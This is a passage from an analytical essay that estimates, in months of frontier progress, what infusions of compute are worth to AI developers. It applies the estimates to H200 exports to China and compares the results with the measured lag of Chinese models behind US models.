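A developer can also use its new compute for experiments, which lead to better methods later. Whitfill and colleagues model this as

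rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is overall algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much more research extra compute allows, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If E suddenly rises tenfold, research speeds up, then slows towards its old pace as the easier improvements run out. In the long run, efficiency is 10^(λ/β) times what it would have been without the extra compute.

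If compute is the only input to research, their value of 0.95 for λ/β means that experiments add 95% to the long-run value of an infusion of compute. If labour is two-thirds of the input and compute one-third, and the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent falls to 0.31 and experiments add 31%.

The shares of compute and labour may be the wrong way round. Whitfill and colleagues cite *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and a summary of that essay puts compute's share at about two-thirds. Its growth rates support that reading. In natural logarithms, they are 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for efficiency. Weighting compute by two-thirds makes the combined input grow by 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives about 0.95. Weighting compute by one-third would give a ratio of 1.1 instead. If two-thirds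 is correct, experiments add 64%.

| Share of compute in research | Long-run efficiency from ten times the experiments | Total value of a tenfold infusion |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from experiments | Unchanged | 8.4 months |
| One-third | 2.1 times | 11.0 months |
| Two-thirds | 4.3 times | 13.7 months |
| Compute is the only input | 8.9 times | 16.3 months |

These figures assume 27-fold yearly growth in effective compute and no scale dependence. The gain from experiments arrives gradually. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes a matter of months while compute is growing quickly, but a developer also has to train a new model that includes the improvements.

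The calculation assumes that a given percentage increase in compute always boosts research by the same percentage, regardless of how many researchers there are to use it. But the same staff might struggle to design and interpret ten times as many experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well compute and researchers can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. AI that does more of the research could relieve a shortage of staff, and would also bring the feedback threshold closer.

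Adding the gain from experiments to the gain from scale-dependent algorithms could also count some progress twice. Epoch AI points out that existing estimates of research returns credit research with software progress that may have come from larger training runs. If d is 0.39 and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, scaling alone raises measured efficiency 1.8-fold a year, which is a third of sixfold progress in logarithms. Removing that third would reduce the return to research from 0.95 to about 0.64, and the gain from experiments in the two-thirds case from 64% to 43%.

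A developer can also change how it divides its compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If a developer with that split doubled its total compute, it could keep the same amount for experiments and use eleven times as much for final runs. It would get the gain from larger training runs sooner, but give up the better methods that extra experiments would have produced.

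Large experiments may be especially valuable when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, because small tests can hide the benefit of methods that help only in large runs, and methods that do well in small tests may fail in larger ones. Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a central question in forecasting AI progress. Forethought suggests that larger experiments could partly substitute for researchers' judgment, because a big advantage is easier to notice.

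*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations needed to develop a method from the hardware capacity required. Some innovations require training large models, while others take few operations but need many chips at once. A developer with too few chips could complete the first kind of work by taking longer, but not the second.

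The gain from experiments mostly disappears when a developer takes its methods from others. If it adopts improvements as leading developers publish them, or as researchers change jobs, its efficiency rises at the leaders' pace however few experiments it runs. Extra compute still allows a larger training run, and may make the borrowed methods more effective if their inventors designed them for larger budgets. But the developer should add the 31%, 64% or 95% only if its own experiments would find improvements it couldn't get otherwise, or would find them sooner.

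## The same infusion under each assumption

Applying the same two infusions of compute under every assumption shows how much each assumption matters. One is a tenfold rise, and the other is a 3.5-fold rise based on a projection of how much exports of Nvidia's H200 could add to China's compute. The H200 is a powerful chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. In January 2026 the US began to consider licences for its sale to China case by case, up to a cap. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cap at about 890,000 chips. That many would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level, to about 3.5 times that level.

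The results below, in months of frontier progress, are new calculations from the published estimates. Each row after the first changes only one of the first row's assumptions.

| Assumption | 3.5 times the compute | 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth returns (k = 0.168, frontier rising 0.55 units a year) | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Low slope (k = 0.12) | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| High slope (k = 0.20) | 5.5 | 10.0 |
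| Faster frontier (0.689 units a year) | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Slope that halves over a tenfold rise | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Methods that gain from scale (d = 0.39) | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Extra experiments also improve methods | 6.0 to 8.9 | 11.0 to 16.3 |
| All progress follows training compute | 9 to 11 | 17 to 20 |
| All new compute goes to inference | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| RL compute alone rises | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Chance of crossing a threshold | 18% | 33% |

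The range for experiments depends on whether compute is a third of the input to research or the only input. Where all progress follows training compute, the range comes from frontier training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. The inference and RL rows use Ord's exchange rates and multiply only inference compute or only RL compute by 3.5 or 10. The last row assumes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next three orders of magnitude.

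When the slope is constant, the smaller infusion is worth 54% as much as the larger one, because ln 3.5 is 54% of ln 10. With a falling slope, it is worth 63% as much, because the first doublings bring the largest gains.

### Which assumptions matter most

The value of extra compute depends most on what the developer uses it for. A tenfold rise in RL compute alone is worth a third as much as the smooth baseline of 8.4 months. If all progress follows training compute, the value is 2.0 to 2.4 times the baseline, and counting the benefit of experiments makes it 1.3 to 1.95 times. Raising only inference compute gives a value a third below the baseline. The remaining assumptions matter less. The low slope lowers the value by 29%, the falling slope by 25% and the faster frontier by 20%, while the high slope raises it by 19% and scale-dependent methods raise it by 18%.

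The biggest effects come from extreme cases, such as a developer that scales up only RL. As modelled here, assuming falling rather than smooth returns changes the value of a tenfold infusion by about two months. A tenfold infusion is worth almost four months more than a 3.5-fold one, so someone valuing a real infusion may learn more by finding out its size than by working out the shape of the returns curve.

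The pace of the frontier could matter much more than the table suggests. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If that held for the whole frontier, a tenfold infusion would be worth only 3.4 months. Assumptions can also compound, as when a slope that starts at 0.12 and then halves is combined with the faster pace of 0.689, which gives 3.6 months.

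### Dividing the compute between pretraining and RL

Suppose a developer puts 90% of its training compute into pretraining and 10% into RL, and then gets ten times as much. Let P and R be the factors by which it increases each. If RL's slope is a third of pretraining's, as Ord estimates, and the two gains simply add,

months = 12 × 0.168 × (ln P + ln R / 3) / 0.55

If the developer scales both pretraining and RL compute tenfold, the sum in brackets is 2.30 + 0.77 = 3.07, and the infusion is worth 11.3 months. If it puts all the new compute into RL, RL compute rises 91-fold, from 10% to 910% of the old total. The sum is then 1.50, and the infusion is worth 5.5 months.

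| Use of the new compute | P and R in the tenfold case | Months from 3.5 times the compute | Months from 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale both equally | 10 and 10 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| All into RL | 1 and 91 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| All into pretraining | 11 and 1 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Three parts pretraining to one part RL | 8.3 and 25 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Scaling both is worth about twice as much as putting everything into RL. The exact split hardly matters, since the best one gains only 0.4 months over keeping the old one. At the frontier's faster pace since 2024, scaling both is worth 9.0 months and putting everything into RL is worth 4.4.

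The assumption that the gains add probably understates the advantage of scaling both, because in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining also gained more from RL. The 5.5 months for RL alone may also be too high, because Khatri and colleagues' best recipe would make nearly all of its gain well before a 91-fold increase. But if RL's slope were twice Ord's estimate, scaling both would be worth 14.1 months and RL alone 11.0, so the choice between them would matter much less.

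Developers also need compute to serve their customers. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand already took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute. Suppose that share is 80% and total compute rises 3.5-fold. A developer that keeps serving the same demand can raise its training compute from 20% of the old total to 270%, a 13.5-fold increase worth 9.5 months on the smooth view. A developer that keeps the old split between training and serving gains the 4.6 months in the table, and one that uses all the new chips to serve more customers gains nothing in capability.

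### How much new compute has reached China

The 3.5-fold rise is a national total that many companies would have to share, and most of the chips behind it have not arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were the first two to receive them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

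American supply has since stopped too. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but no longer ships them and has no current plans to resume.

If 890,000 chips would add 250% to China's processing power, the projected baseline equals about 356,000 H200s. We can use this baseline to value smaller deliveries on the smooth view, assuming every developer's training compute grows in proportion.

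| H200s delivered | China's processing power | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (for example, five companies with 10,000 each) | 1.14 times the baseline | 0.5 |
| 200,000 (upper end of reported approvals) | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 600,000 (the Hong Kong stockpile) | 2.7 times | 3.6 |
| 890,000 (the export cap) | 3.5 times | 4.6 |

Based on reported deliveries, the actual infusion so far is probably worth weeks of progress rather than months. But H200s are only one source of new compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules, and Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad.

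An infusion can multiply a single developer's compute by much more or much less than the national infusion multiplies the country's. Ten thousand H200s would be a tenfold infusion only for a developer that already had the equivalent of about 1,100, and ByteDance and Tencent have far more. IAPS considers a case in which DeepSeek gets 280,000 H200s, almost a third of the cap and enough to match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March. That would be a tenfold infusion if DeepSeek already had the equivalent of about 31,000.

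Unlimited exports could have produced a tenfold infusion for China as a whole, at least in new chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. Between scenarios that measure chips in the same way, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 5 to 23. Part of that drop reflects less new compute for the US rather than more for China, because in some scenarios factories make H200s instead of newer chips for American buyers. China also already has chips, so its total compute would grow by a smaller factor than its supply of new compute.

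IFP adds that H200s deliver about 70% as much training compute per dollar as Nvidia's newer B300. On the smooth view, a developer with a fixed budget who has to buy the older chip loses 1.3 months of progress.

### Comparison with the lag of Chinese models

The same formulas predict how far one developer should trail another that uses the same methods but has more compute. The gap between American and Chinese developers is the obvious case to check.

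| Assumption | Lag with a fifth of the compute | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth returns | 5.9 months | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Low slope | 4.2 months | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Faster frontier | 4.7 months | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Falling slope | 4.9 months | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| All progress follows training compute | 12 to 14 months | 17 to 20 | 34 to 40 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the US has five times as much advanced AI compute as China, and in its scenario China stays three to six months behind through 2028. On the smooth view, a fivefold advantage is worth 5.9 months, which falls within that range. But the group's lag is a forecast that it doesn't derive from the fivefold ratio. It argues that the compute in a single project matters more than the national total. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while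 American compute stays spread across companies and the leading one has 15 to 20%. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which is worth 1.5 to 2.5 months on the smooth view. For China to be three to six months behind, compute would have to be worth more than the smooth view implies, or the US would need some other advantage.

Without such a national project, the compute gap between individual developers can be wider than the gap between their countries. AI Futures put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. Lin says US labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

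Under most of these assumptions, a gap that large would suggest longer lags than those measured. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, which is also the usual US lead in its data.

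If Lin's lower figure of a tenfold gap is right, the smooth view fits these lags well. With a hundredfold gap, only the falling slope comes close to fitting them. If all progress followed training compute, even a tenfold gap would mean a lag of at least 17 months, longer than any that Epoch AI has measured. So if the tenfold figure is roughly right, Chinese developers have had some source of progress other than training compute.

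Estimates from later in 2026 are mostly shorter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July. American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier, or 6.1 months earlier if one compares trend lines instead of individual models. These are backward-looking gaps, the kind that a figure in months of progress predicts. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the follower's pace. On recent trends, Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after its April release.

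Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla study that found the same figure for Chinese open-weight models.

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. The open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparison trailed by eight ECI points on average, which would be a lag of 6.9 months if the frontier advanced 14 points a year. At about 24 points a year, the same gap would be a lag of four months. Part of the apparent catching up may therefore come from faster progress at the frontier.

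Training compute for individual models allows a more direct check. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 14 times as much training compute. At the Llama families' average slope of about four ECI points, GPT-5 should have scored 10 to 11 points higher than the Qwen model, but it scored 4.7 points higher. Grok 4, from the same summer, took about 100 times as much compute as the Qwen model. The same slope predicts a lead of almost 19 points, but Grok 4 scored only 2.2 points higher.

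Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but an error large enough to explain the second result is hard to imagine. Differences in methods are a more likely explanation, and they also occur outside China. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Developers working at the same time evidently can differ so much in how well they use compute that the compute ratio alone is a poor predictor of how any two models will compare.

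### Why copying and shared methods spoil the test

Some of the progress of Chinese models comes from American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers and patents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs to train Chinese rivals. Suppose that copying makes a developer's training three times as efficient. If the frontier's effective compute grows 27-fold a year, the copying is worth four months, so a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute would trail by 4.4 months instead of 8.4. An observer who didn't know about the copying would conclude that compute was worth about half its true value. The actual benefit of copying is unknown. scaling01 attributes some of the recent gains to it but also points out that following is easier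 than leading, because followers can see which directions worked at the frontier.

Methods also spread without copying a model's outputs. AI Futures argues that companies learn one another's algorithms from published papers, from talking to rival models and from hiring rivals' researchers, which keeps the leading companies in both countries within about a year of each other. If improvements reach the follower after a delay of τ months,

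lag in months = 12 × ln(m) / g + τ × g_A / g

Here m is the ratio of the two developers' compute, and g_A is again the part of g that comes from better methods. With sixfold yearly growth in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in compute, each month of delay adds 0.54 months to the lag. A seven-month lag is therefore consistent with either a 6.8-fold compute gap and no delay or a 3.8-fold gap and a four-month delay.

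The compute gap is no easier to measure. National totals don't show how many chips each company has, and a count of chips inside China leaves out those Chinese developers rent abroad. Lin's comparison covers all of a lab's compute, much of which isn't used for training.

The measured lag also depends on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro roughly matched two-month-old American models. On CAISI's set, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so its figure deserves more weight, but the six-month difference is larger than the difference between most rows in the table. Comparing public models may also understate the American lead. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks the gap may be widening because US companies have many unreleased models.

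Recent restrictions, which take compute away, don't offer a better test, because a delay between releases doesn't measure a loss of capability. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval means losing half the supply. Yet on the smooth view, losing half its compute sets a developer back by only 2.5 months, because it could train a somewhat weaker model and release it on time.

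In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. On the smooth view, an increase in the lag from five months to nine would match the effect of a threefold cut in compute. But the US government and American developers are tightening access to chips and model outputs at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes, and losing the outputs could lengthen the lag even if compute stayed the same.
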